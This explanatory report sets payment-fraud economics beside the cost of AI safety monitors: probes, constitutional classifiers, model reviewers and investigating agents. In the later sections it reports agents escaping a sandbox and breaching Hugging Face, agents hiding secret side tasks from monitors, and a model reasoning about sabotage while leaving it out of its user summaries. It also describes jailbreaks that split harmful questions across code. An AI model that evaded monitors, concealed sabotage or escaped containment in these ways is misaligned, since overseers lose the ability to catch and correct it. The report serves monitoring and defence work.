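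The survey is much less reliable on the size of fraud losses. Merchants put theirs at 3.5% of online revenue (350 basis points), while members of the association reported 0.6% (60 basis points). In the Federal Reserve data, fraud on debit payments made without the physical card cost 9.5 basis points of all debit spending. Those payments made up nearly half of debit spending, so they lost about 20 basis points of their value to fraud. Merchants face some kinds of fraud that card data miss, such as false refund claims, but a gap this wide probably also means that some respondents were guessing.

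The reported spending is even harder to believe. *Costly War against Ecommerce Fraud* (Shaffer, 2023) reports that merchants in the survey's 2023 edition spent 11% of online revenue on fraud management. Small and medium-sized firms said their share had doubled in a year, from 6% to 12%. Eleven percent is 1,100 basis points, which is almost 200 times what debit issuers spend and more than the profit margin of many retailers. Some respondents may have included other payment costs or given their spending as a share of a budget smaller than online revenue.

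The direction of these budgets is clearer. The share of fraud managers who named lower operating costs as their top priority rose from 10% in 2024 to 29% in 2026, according to Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), its edition of the same survey. Just over half expected spending on fraud staff to stay flat or fall over the next two years, and about as many had spent more time on fraud in the past year. The 2026 survey included more European and Latin American merchants than before, which may explain part of the change in priorities.

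### How the number of analysts sets the alert threshold

A firm can change an alert threshold in minutes, but hiring and training an analyst takes months, so in the short run it sets the threshold based on how many analysts it has.

Suppose an online shop gets 100,000 orders a day and automatically refuses any with a fraud probability above 50%. An analyst takes six minutes to check an order and can check 80 in a shift. These numbers are invented, but when fraud is rare, there are typically far more orders at each lower level of risk.

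| Fraud probability | Orders a day | Analysts needed | Frauds each analyst finds a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | 800 | 10 | 24 |
| 10% to 20% | 1,200 | 15 | 11 |
| 5% to 10% | 3,200 | 40 | 6 |
| 3% to 5% | 4,800 | 60 | 3 |

With 10 analysts, the shop has to set its review threshold at 20%. It needs 25 analysts to lower the threshold to 10%, and 125 to lower it to 3%. If a review costs $3 and a missed fraud costs $100, as in the earlier example, even the last 100 analysts save more than they cost, because each costs $240 a day and prevents about $320 of fraud. A shop with a fixed staff of 10 gives up that saving and has to use the score alone to accept or refuse the orders it can't review.

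Now suppose orders double during a sale. The top band has 1,600 orders a day, and the analysts can still check only 800. If the shop keeps its threshold at 20%, the queue grows by 800 orders a day and honest customers wait for their parcels. It can raise the threshold until only 800 orders qualify, but then some orders it would have reviewed last week get no review. Or it can limit each review to three minutes, but hurried analysts will probably make more mistakes.

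A fixed threshold is therefore safe only if the firm has spare analysts for busy days. A firm that instead reviews a fixed number of the riskiest orders never has a backlog, but its protection is weakest when fraud surges, because the new fraud pushes other suspicious orders out of the queue.

### Why firms accept some fraud

The writer Patrick McKenzie argues in an essay that the optimal amount of fraud is not zero. Anyone who sells to strangers could eliminate payment fraud by refusing to sell. Short of that, each further reduction either costs more money than the last or makes more honest customers give up.

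The table shows a made-up merchant with $10 million in annual sales. "Lost honest sales" is the profit lost when the merchant refuses genuine orders or buyers abandon them.

| Controls | Spending | Fraud losses | Lost honest sales | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Fixed rules | $10,000 | $120,000 | $10,000 | $140,000 |
| Rules and a scoring model | $30,000 | $50,000 | $15,000 | $95,000 |
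| Rules, model and human review | $70,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $110,000 |
| Strict identity checks on every buyer | $90,000 | $5,000 | $200,000 | $295,000 |

This merchant does best with rules and a scoring model, though it still loses 50 basis points to fraud. Adding human review would cut fraud by another $20,000 and save $5,000 of legitimate sales, but cost an extra $40,000. Strict checks would nearly eliminate fraud but leave the merchant about as badly off as it would be with no controls.

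Australian issuers appear to make the same tradeoff when their customers buy from overseas websites. They still approve these payments, although more than 1% of the money spent is lost to fraud. That rate is much higher than the domestic one, but nearly all the buyers are honest, and refusing every payment would stop them from buying overseas.

Firms also accept some losses after they occur. Merchants in Visa's edition of the survey spent an average of $82 to resolve each dispute in which a customer had abused the refund system over a genuine purchase. At that average, disputing a $30 order costs more than letting the customer keep the money, although a merchant that never contests small claims may attract more of them.

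The argument works best when losses are small and someone can repay them. An issuer can refund a $78 fraud and cover it with next month's fees, but no refund can undo a successful attack with a biological weapon. The reasoning still applies there, because a deployer could always prevent more misuse by refusing more legitimate biology questions, but a miss does so much more harm that the acceptable rate of misses would be far lower than in payments. A merchant can also watch its losses accumulate and tighten its controls in time, but that approach fails if the first loss is a catastrophe.

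### What false declines cost

Estimates of the cost of refusing honest customers are the least reliable figures in the record, because firms rarely learn which refused payments were genuine.

In the Merchant Risk Council survey, 38% of fraud managers estimated their false positive rate at between 2% and 5% of orders, 27% said between 5% and 10%, and 13% said it was above 10%. These answers don't fit the survey's finding that merchants rejected an average of 5.2% of orders on suspicion of fraud, since wrongly rejected orders are only a part of all rejected orders. Some respondents may have meant the share of rejected orders that were genuine, but then answers of 2% to 10% would be far below the 30% to 70% that analysts have estimated.

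Rough estimates of what false declines cost merchants vary widely depending on which of these sources is used. If merchants reject 5.2% of orders and 70% of those are genuine, they turn away 3.6% of all orders by mistake. At a 20% profit margin, this costs 73 basis points of sales, several times the roughly 20 basis points lost to fraud on remote debit payments. If a merchant instead wrongly blocks only 0.1% of legitimate payments, the rate that Stripe reports for its own product, the cost is 2 basis points. Stripe's figure excludes payments that the card issuer declines, and the higher estimate assumes that no rejected customers come back with another card. Still, the range is too wide for a firm to set a sensible threshold, so it would need to measure its own false declines, for instance by letting a random sample of suspicious payments through.

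Many of the available estimates come from companies that sell fraud tools, which benefit if the problem looks large and their own products look accurate. Adyen, a payment company, reports that 50% of merchants experience false declines, meaning they refuse honest orders, according to American Banker's *Adyen says friendly fraud, AI pose threats*. That figure doesn't measure how much money merchants lose, and almost any merchant that refuses orders will refuse some honest ones. Estimates of lost sales can also mislead. At a 20% margin, counting the full price of a refused order exaggerates the immediate cost fivefold.

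### Why observed spending need not be the right amount

The data show what firms spent and what they lost, but not what they would have lost if they had spent more. They are therefore not enough to justify a budget of, say, 5.7 basis points or $1.17 per dollar of the firm's own losses.

Comparing firms doesn't show whether spending more on prevention reduces losses. Issuers with more than 100 million transactions a year spent 5.7 basis points on prevention and lost 4.7 themselves, while medium-sized issuers spent 3.6 and lost 6.3. The larger issuers may have lost less because they spent more, but they also have more data to train their models on, and different customers. Among card types, however, prepaid cards have both the highest spending and the highest losses, probably because firms spend more where there is more fraud.

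Whether a firm should spend more on fraud control depends on how much the extra spending would reduce its losses. If 1% more spending cuts losses by 1%, the extra spending breaks even when spending equals losses. If it cuts losses by only 0.5%, it breaks even when spending is half of losses. Issuers who spend $1.17 per dollar of their own losses would be spending the right amount for themselves if 1% more spending cut those losses by about 1.17%. The Federal Reserve survey doesn't measure that effect, so issuers could be spending too much or too little even when only their own losses are counted.

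The level of spending that is best for issuers may also differ from the level that is best for all parties together. Issuers' share of fraud losses fell from 60% in 2011 to 28% in 2023, as merchants and cardholders absorbed more. In basis points, issuers' own losses barely changed, from 4.7 to 5.0, while total losses more than doubled. An issuer that looked only at its own accounts would have seen little reason to act. If issuers had reached their own break-even point in 2023, and extra prevention would have reduced everyone's losses by the same percentage, the next dollar they spent would have saved them one dollar and saved all parties together about $3.60. The true gain could well be smaller, because fraud that falls on merchants may respond less to issuers' spending.

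The same divided incentives can make an issuer too strict. When it declines a genuine debit payment, it loses a fee that averages 23 cents on transactions subject to the US fee cap, while the merchant may lose a $20 profit and the cardholder has to find another way to pay.

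## What each kind of AI monitor costs to run

The cost of monitoring an AI model varies widely. The cheapest kind of monitor adds less than 0.001% to the compute used by the model it monitors, while an agent that investigates a serious incident can use hundreds of dollars of compute per transcript.

### Activation probes

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The simplest probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the text looks. Cunningham and colleagues work out the cost for Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, using 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each number:

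2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token

A probe needs about 380,000 operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The watched model needs about 54 billion, so the probe adds 0.0007% to the compute and the separate model adds about 15%. If the watched model had twice as many layers, each twice as wide, the probe would still need only 1.5 million operations per token.

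Other teams report similar gaps. Kramár, Engels and colleagues found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that Google's probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read each prompt. McKenzie and colleagues reported in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) that probes cost about a millionth as much. The ratio depends on which language model the probe replaces, but in each case the probe's compute adds very little to a budget.

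A probe adds this little compute only if it runs while the watched model is running. Saving the activations would take about 377 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number, or 75 gigabytes for a 200,000-token agent session. Cunningham and colleagues found during training that moving saved activations in and out of storage was a worse bottleneck than recomputing them. A deployer that later decides to probe old sessions would therefore have to run the full model over the text again, which takes about as much compute as running a monitor of the same size.

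Probes also have development costs. A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so each new model needs a new probe. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and that training on long prompts raised training costs more than tenfold. They designed a different probe that did better on long prompts after training on short ones. A large deployer can spread the cost of such work over billions of requests, so it adds less to the cost of each request than it would for a small deployer.

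### External classifiers and reused layers

An external classifier has to process the text separately from the model it monitors, so even a small one can be expensive. For example, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to screen prompts for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of inference, according to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025).

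Their study covered ways to avoid that compute use by reusing the watched model's own computation, including probes and a copy of the model's last layer retrained as a classifier. The copy takes its input from the layer below, which has already run, so the deployer has to run only one extra layer.

The team trained each monitor on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. They then compared the monitors with separate classifiers in four sizes, which used 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as the monitored model.

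| Monitor | Overhead | Overhead of separate classifiers with similar detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over the whole prompt | 0.1% | Worse than the 0.6% classifier |
| Probe, highest running average | 0.1% | Between 2% and 9% |
| Probe, with a question added to the prompt | 3% | Between 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About 25% |

The 0.1% and 4.25% figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the design of its models confidential. The running average helps because a short harmful passage barely changes the average over a whole long prompt. Asking the watched model whether the prompt is harmful takes more compute because the model has to process the added question.

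In this test, retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers took more compute than retraining one but gave no clear improvement. The test included attacks that people had written against other Claude models with different safeguards, but nobody attacked these monitors directly. An attacker who could experiment on a probe might find weaknesses that those attacks missed.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also used the low-compute monitors as the first stage of a cascade. The second stage was a classifier as large as the monitored model. Running this classifier on everything would add a compute overhead of 100%.

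If total overhead is limited to 5%, a probe that uses 0.1% leaves 4.9% for the second stage, enough to escalate 4.9% of prompts. The retrained layer uses 4.25%, so it can escalate only 0.75%. The retrained layer is the better detector on its own, but the probe made a better first stage under this limit. The best cascades used less than a tenth of the large classifier's compute without a significant loss of performance. That could still mean an overhead of almost 10%, because the second stage was so large.

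### Constitutional Classifiers from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's safeguards against weapons-related misuse became much cheaper to run in about a year. The first generation used one external classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the model's answer. Anthropic trained the classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content.

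An early prototype of Anthropic's classifiers withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by 183 outside participants, but it refused too many harmless questions and used too much compute to be practical. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (February 2025) describes a version that uses less compute. In a test with 10,000 synthetic attacks, it reduced the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, while adding 23.7% to compute costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version for a week. In about 3,700 hours of attempts, four participants got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most or all of the questions.

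Attackers later got past this design by exploiting the separation between the two classifiers. Some split a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and had the model reassemble it, and others had the model disguise its answer. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It used 50% more compute than the first generation because it read answers with a Haiku-sized model instead of a smaller one.

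The next version was a two-stage cascade of external classifiers, and the production version replaced the first stage with a probe. Cunningham and colleagues compare all four systems, using their own implementation of the first generation as the baseline.

| System | Compute relative to first generation | Refusals on real traffic | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
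|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production system | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. (Red-teamers are people who attack a system to find its weaknesses.)

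The compute column doesn't show overhead directly. If the first generation added 23.7%, the production system would add 3.5% of that, or 0.8%. Anthropic gives a similar figure, about 1%, for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, but the match is only approximate because the systems in the comparison protected different models.

The refusal rate improved less than Anthropic's summary suggests. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% was about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. Measured from the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third. The production system also flagged more traffic than either of the two versions before it.

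The evidence that the production system is harder to break is also thin. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. If it were as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, they would have found 1.7 on average, with almost an even chance of finding one or none. The evidence for reading questions and answers together is stronger. Red-teamers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries across the three systems that do this, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first generation. However, Anthropic changed half the questions and the rewards partway through, and expert attackers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

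The reduction in compute is much easier to establish. Anthropic cut the compute for this safeguard by a factor of more than 40 from its most compute-intensive version, and tests found no sign that it became easier to break.

### Reproducing the savings by hand

The two-stage cascade used a first classifier that cost about one third as much as the second. It escalated about 10% of traffic. If reading an exchange with the second classifier costs 1 unit, the average cost per exchange is:

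1/3 + 10% × 1 = 0.433

The cheap first-stage classifier contributed 0.333 to this total, or 77% of it, because it had to read everything. Halving the escalation rate to 5% would have saved only 12% of the total.

A probe makes the first stage almost free. In the month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it escalated 5.5% of exchanges, so the average cost became:

0 + 5.5% × 1 = 0.055

That is about one eighth of 0.433, which matches the fall in the table from 27.8% to 3.5%. Nearly all the remaining cost depends on the escalation rate. If a new kind of harmless traffic or a wave of attacks doubled the rate to 11%, the cost would double too.

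The same arithmetic shows where the rest of the savings came from. If the two-stage cascade's 27.8% corresponds to 0.433 units, running the second classifier on everything would have cost about 64% of the first generation's compute. The original exchange classifier cost 150%, so newer models and more efficient software cut the cost by a factor of 2.3. Adding the first-stage classifier cut it by another 2.3, and replacing that classifier with a probe cut it by 7.9. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 43. (Cunningham and colleagues attribute a factor of 3 to the updated second classifier, which doesn't quite fit their other figures, perhaps because of rounding or costs that the simple formula leaves out.)

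Google's results follow the same pattern. Kramár and colleagues paired a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized language model. The combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. Since the probe is nearly free, about 2% of the prompts must have gone to Flash. Sending it 8% gave the lowest error rate and would cost about one twelfth as much as using Flash on every prompt, though the margins of error were wide. Google drew on these findings in using probes against cyber misuse in its public Gemini products.

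### Model-based reviewers and a long agent session

A model-based reviewer needs no special training, so a deployer can rent one at list price. Its overhead is:

(tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price) ÷ cost of the monitored run

The cost of the monitored run depends heavily on caching. At each step, the agent's model receives the whole transcript so far and, without caching, processes all of it again. A provider that offers caching keeps the results of earlier processing and charges less for text the model has already read.

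Suppose an agent runs on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a 3-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). In October 2026, Moonshot charged $2.00 per million input tokens, $0.20 per million cached input tokens and $10.00 per million output tokens, according to ModelIndex.ai's *Kimi K3.1 Pro API Pricing & Speed*. The agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files and takes 100 steps. At each step it writes 500 tokens and receives 1,500 from its tools, so the final transcript is 210,000 tokens long.

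| Part of the session | Tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text for the first time | 208,000 | $0.42 | $0.42 |
| Reading the same text again | 10,692,000 | $21.38 | $2.14 |
| Writing | 50,000 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Total | | $22.30 | $3.05 |

When the session ends, a second copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro reads the transcript once and writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a verdict. This costs $0.44, which adds 2% to the session's cost if it ran without caching and 14% if it ran with caching. The percentage is higher with caching because caching makes the agent cheaper but doesn't lower the cost of a reviewer that reads everything once.

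A smaller reviewer costs less. *Kimi K2 0905 API Pricing & Speed* gives the November 2026 price of Moonshot's older Kimi K2 0905 as $0.60 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written. At those prices, it could do the same review for $0.13, or 4% of the cached session's cost.

Reviewing the session while it is still running costs more, because the reviewer has to review it repeatedly. The next table assumes that each interim review covers the whole transcript so far and produces a 200-token verdict.

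| Reviewer | When it reads the transcript | Cost | Overhead on the $3.05 session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 0905 | Once, at the end | $0.13 | 4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Once, at the end | $0.44 | 14% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with caching | After every tenth step | $0.64 | 21% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with caching | After every step | $2.80 | 92% |
| Kimi K2 0905, without caching | After every step | $6.71 | 220% |

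The listing for Kimi K2 0905 gives no cached price, so using it for frequent reviews costs more than twice as much as using the model with the higher list price. A reviewer that read only the newest steps would cost much less than any of these, but it could miss harm that builds up slowly.

The 21% for a review after every tenth step is close to the roughly 20% that The Next Web reported for OpenAI's riskiest workloads. OpenAI uses several kinds of monitor, so the similarity doesn't explain its figure.

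Monitoring overhead also depends on the size of the cache discount. Moonshot takes 90% off the price of cached text for Kimi K3.1 Pro. For the earlier Kimi K3, three of the providers in *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* took off only about 30% to 70%. At the prices charged by Wafer, one of those three, the same session would cost $5.71 and one full review by the same model would cost $0.18, an overhead of only 3%.

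The reviewer's overhead is 14% at list prices but about 100% when measured in operations. With caching, the agent's model and a reviewer of the same size each process the 210,000 tokens once, so by the 2N rule they perform about the same number of operations. This is why Kramár and colleagues warn that monitoring everything with a comparably capable model could double the cost. The list-price figure is lower because $2.64 of the $3.05 pays for writing and for rereading cached text. Writing happens one token at a time, which uses chips less efficiently than reading, and the cache takes up memory, so a laboratory that runs its own hardware would probably find its true overhead between the two figures.

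### Investigating agents

An investigating agent is a reviewer that can search logs, open files and decide what to read next. OpenAI's monitoring system includes one. The length of the transcript doesn't limit the cost, because the agent may reread some passages many times and follow leads into other records.

The best public cost figure comes from an unusually large investigation. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the break-in and used AI agents for much of the analysis. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 in API credits. The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had set up. OpenAI had to raise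 the team's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

That is about $300 per transcript, even if none of the money went on the message board. Having Kimi K2 0905 read 2 million tokens once would cost $1.20, although it would have to read them in pieces. So the investigation cost about 250 times as much per transcript as one reading by Kimi K2 0905.

A deployer can still afford investigations at this price if they are rare. If one in 100,000 sessions like the $3.05 one led to a $300 investigation, the average cost would be 0.3 cents per session, an overhead of 0.1%. At one in 1,000, the overhead would be 10%. A false alarm that leads to an investigation is therefore expensive. Most investigations would probably be smaller than METR's, which had to reconstruct how a large group of agents had worked together.

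### Goodfire's price comparison

In October 2026, Goodfire, a startup that develops tools for examining what happens inside AI models, put the cost of monitoring a million exchanges with probes at about $185. It put the cost of using a language model as the judge at about $200,000, or about 1,100 times as much.

The $200,000 comes to 20 cents per exchange, which pays for reading 100,000 tokens at Kimi K3.1 Pro's price. That makes sense for long agent transcripts or a very expensive judge, but it would be far too high for ordinary chats. Kimi K2 0905 could read a 2,000-token exchange and write a 200-token verdict for 0.17 cents, or $1,700 per million exchanges. The probe would also cost less on shorter texts, so the ratio between the judge's cost and the probe's might change less than the dollar amounts.

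Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) calls using a second model to judge whether agents cheated to get credit for a task "slow and prohibitively expensive". As an example of the scale involved, it cites an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. If each transcript were 2,000 tokens long, Kimi K2 0905 could read them all for about $580,000, which a large AI company could afford for an important investigation. At 100,000 tokens each, the price would be $29 million. Whether a judge is prohibitively expensive depends on the number and length of the transcripts the deployer needs to read.

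Goodfire benefits if deployers conclude that judges cost too much, because it sells software built on probes. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that Anthropic has invested in Goodfire and that OpenAI considered buying it. These commercial interests don't make Goodfire's figures wrong. Google's researchers also found that probes cost a tiny fraction of what language models do, and the arithmetic for a single probe supports both findings. But before budgeting for a 1,100-fold saving, a deployer should check which judge and what length of exchange the comparison assumes.

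Goodfire built monitors for the Japanese company Rakuten to detect personal information in text, and reported that they cost between one five-hundredth and one tenth as much as common judges of similar accuracy.

### What a firm can buy without access to the model

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can read the activations of their own models, but a firm that uses a closed model through an interface receives only text, so it can't attach a probe. It has to either pay for a second model to read the text or rely on whatever monitoring the supplier already does.

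The extra cost can be large. In the Gemma example, the developer would run the 0.0007% probe, while an outside firm would run the 15% classifier. Merchants have a similar disadvantage in payments, because the card issuer can see a buyer's whole spending history, while the merchant sees mainly its own orders.

Relying on the AI supplier's safeguards costs the firm little or nothing extra, but the supplier chooses what to monitor. For example, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers don't check whether a bank's customer service agent has sent one client's records to another client, so the bank would need its own monitor for that.

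Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so a firm can run the model itself and read all its activations. Moonshot scheduled the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights for 4 November 2026. At four bits per parameter, they would take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory, so hosting the model makes sense only for a firm with a lot of traffic or strict security needs. A firm that rents an open model from a hosting company normally gets only the model's text, not its activations.

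A cheaper option is to put the probe on a different model. For Rakuten, Goodfire used a "sidecar", a separate model that reads the text and whose activations the probes examine. Probing the sidecar scored 96% on the task, while asking the same model for a verdict scored 51%. The deployer pays for the sidecar to read every token, which costs about as much as running an external classifier of the same size, but the sidecar doesn't have to write anything.

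Small text classifiers can narrow the gap further. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small model to spot cheating in agents' transcripts. It roughly matched a language model judge on their test at about one ten-thousandth of the cost per transcript, and it needed no access to the agent's activations. The result covers only one kind of misconduct on one collection of transcripts. A firm would also need labelled examples of the behaviour it wanted to catch, whereas a general reviewer costs more to run but needs only written instructions to start.

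AI companies could also share a probe's result without revealing the activations. They could return a risk score with each answer for almost no extra compute, much as card networks already attach one to some authorization requests. The main drawback is that attackers could open accounts too and adjust their prompts until the score fell.

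## How much detection more compute buys

A more capable monitor costs more per transcript and usually catches more. In October 2026, OpenAI tested three of its GPT-5.6 models as monitors on recorded incidents. Luna, the least capable, marked 20.4% of the incidents as urgent, Terra marked 63.4%, and Sol, the most capable, marked 79.6%.

These percentages match counts of 19, 59 and 74 out of 93, so the test was probably small. With 93 incidents, Sol's true rate could be from about 70% to 87%. OpenAI had also tuned the prompt for Sol. A prompt written for Luna might have narrowed the gap, so a firm choosing between models should tune a prompt for each before comparing them.

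### The price of each extra catch

Whether a stronger monitor is worth buying depends on its price and on how rare the harm is:

cost of each extra catch = extra cost per session ÷ (base rate × gain in recall)

Suppose reviewing a long agent session costs 5 cents with Luna, 15 cents with Terra and 45 cents with Sol, and one session in 10,000 is harmful. The prices and the base rate are invented, but the recall figures are OpenAI's. A million sessions would contain 100 harmful ones.

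| Monitor | Cost per million sessions | Harmful sessions caught | Cost of each extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | $50,000 | 20 | $2,500 |
| Terra | $150,000 | 63 | $2,300 |
| Sol | $450,000 | 80 | $18,500 |

At these prices, Luna is a poor choice, because a deployer willing to pay $2,500 for each of Luna's catches should also pay for Terra. Sol is worth the extra money only if a missed session does more than $18,500 of harm. If one session in 100,000 were harmful, that figure would be $185,000.

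Moving from Luna to Terra raises detection by 43 percentage points, and moving from Terra to Sol raises it by another 16. The second upgrade gains at least as much detection per dollar as the first only if it adds no more than 38% as much to the bill, a threshold that doesn't depend on the invented prices. Prices tend to rise by multiples from one model size to the next, so the second upgrade will usually gain less per dollar.

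### Lowering the alarm bar

A deployer can also catch more by acting on weaker warnings. Sol marked 79.6% of the incidents as urgent. The share rises to 90.3% when we add the cases it would have sent for security review, and to 91.4% when we also add those it would have sent for misalignment review.

The first of these changes raised detection by almost 11 points, two thirds as much as replacing Terra with Sol, without using more compute for the monitor. However, it gives people or automated investigators more alerts to handle. A case in a review queue may also wait longer than an urgent one, which matters if the agent is still running. Lowering the threshold again added only one point, and about 9% of the incidents went undetected at all three thresholds.

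These figures all measure recall. To compare two monitors fairly, a deployer also has to hold their false positive rates equal or account for the difference in false alarms.

### Replaying the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI also ran its monitoring system on the records of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

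Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the system was not running during the real incident. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, and OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards to measure what the models could really do, according to its technical report on the incident. Running any competent monitor on that traffic would therefore have improved detection more than any other available change.

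If harm is spread evenly across traffic, running Terra on all of it catches more than running Sol on less than 80% of it. A deployer with unmonitored traffic should probably extend a mid-priced monitor to that traffic before upgrading the monitor on the rest.

In this case, speed mattered less than coverage. A daily review would also have caught the escape at least six hours before the breach.

The replay is weaker evidence about future attacks because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the break-in, so the people who built the system already knew what this attack looked like.

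### Stronger monitors against stronger agents

In January 2026, METR published a more controlled test, a prototype called SHUSHCAST. An agent gets a main task, such as looking up an election result, and a secret side task, such as installing software with a known security hole. The monitor sees the main task and the transcript but not the secret instructions, and estimates the probability that the agent was doing something other than the main task. METR used six main tasks and nine side tasks, and set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of innocent runs.

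More capable monitors caught more side tasks. METR measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo read a transcript in which the agent downloaded and ran a tool for finding security holes, and put the probability of a side task at zero. The newer GPT-4o noticed the tool but classified it as part of the main task. GPT-5 caught nearly every successful run with that side task.

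Some of the weak monitors' failures came from the length of the transcripts rather than poor judgement. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't fit 23% of the transcripts into its context (the amount of text it can process at once), and METR gave each of those a suspicion score of zero. Splitting long transcripts into pieces might avoid some of these failures without a stronger model.

More capable agents also hid their side tasks better. When the monitor couldn't see the agent's reasoning, the agent was more likely to go undetected the higher the ratio of its time horizon to the monitor's. A deployer that upgrades its agents but keeps the same monitor should therefore expect recall to fall, so part of the monitoring budget goes toward keeping recall at its current level.

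METR's 5% false positive rate is too high for most deployers. With 80% recall and one harmful session in 1,000, only about one flag in 63 would be correct. Anthropic's deployed classifiers flag about one hundredth as much traffic. METR chose 5% because a lower rate would have required many more innocent runs. Even with 120 innocent runs, only about six determine the threshold at 5%. To have six at a false positive rate of 0.05%, METR would have needed 12,000 innocent runs. The test shows that stronger monitors do better, but deployers can't use its recall figures to predict their own, because recall falls when the threshold is raised to reduce false positives.

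### Reading the reasoning as well as the actions

A monitor can catch more if it also reads the agent's reasoning. In METR's test, the average monitor caught 52% of GPT-5's successful side tasks from its actions and outputs alone, and 80% when it could also read the reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose only from 72% to 78%. Part of the difference may be that METR had GPT-5's complete reasoning but only summaries of Claude's. Monitors also caught more of Claude's side tasks without reading its reasoning, which left less room for improvement.

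METR has corrected these numbers twice, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. An earlier version put the GPT-5 figures at 30% and 88%, a gain of 58 points, and the July 2026 correction cut the gain to 28 points.

Britain's AI Security Institute also found that monitors of GPT-5.6 Sol were significantly less reliable when they saw only its actions than when they read its reasoning, according to Forkast. Sol often called its behavior cheating in its reasoning but left it out of the summaries it wrote for users. In 76% of the tests in which it carried on with sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage but did not disclose it.

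Reading the agent's reasoning is also fairly cheap. If the agent in the earlier $3.05 session had written another 100,000 tokens of reasoning, having Kimi K2 0905 read them would have cost 6 cents. For a deployer that already pays for a review, this may be the best way to spend a few more cents. But a firm that buys a closed model may get only summaries of the model's reasoning, or none of it.

### Longer reasoning by the monitor

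The monitor can also reason for longer before it gives a verdict. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested this with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. (A "chain of thought" is the reasoning that a model writes out, and monitorability is how well a monitor can predict an agent's behaviour from what the monitor sees.) OpenAI had many monitors watch the same model, GPT-5 Thinking. Larger monitors generally did better, and monitors that were reasoning models did better when they reasoned for longer. In a separate comparison, with the smaller o4-mini as the watched model, extra reasoning by the monitor helped more when the monitor could read o4-mini's chain of thought.

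Longer reasoning adds proportionally less to the price of a review when the transcript is long. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's prices, raising a monitor's reasoning from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens adds 8 cents per review. The price rises from 44 to 52 cents, or 18%, for the 210,000-token session, and from 2.4 to 10.4 cents, more than fourfold, for a 2,000-token chat. Long reasoning is therefore better value for agent sessions than for ordinary chats.

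OpenAI's two comparisons come from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), which scores monitors by multiplying recall by the share of harmless cases they don't flag, rather than comparing them at a fixed false positive rate. A monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate scores 0.76. So does one with about 77% recall and a 1% false positive rate, although it raises a fifth as many false alarms. When harm is rare, a deployer would much prefer the second monitor, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better monitor for live traffic.

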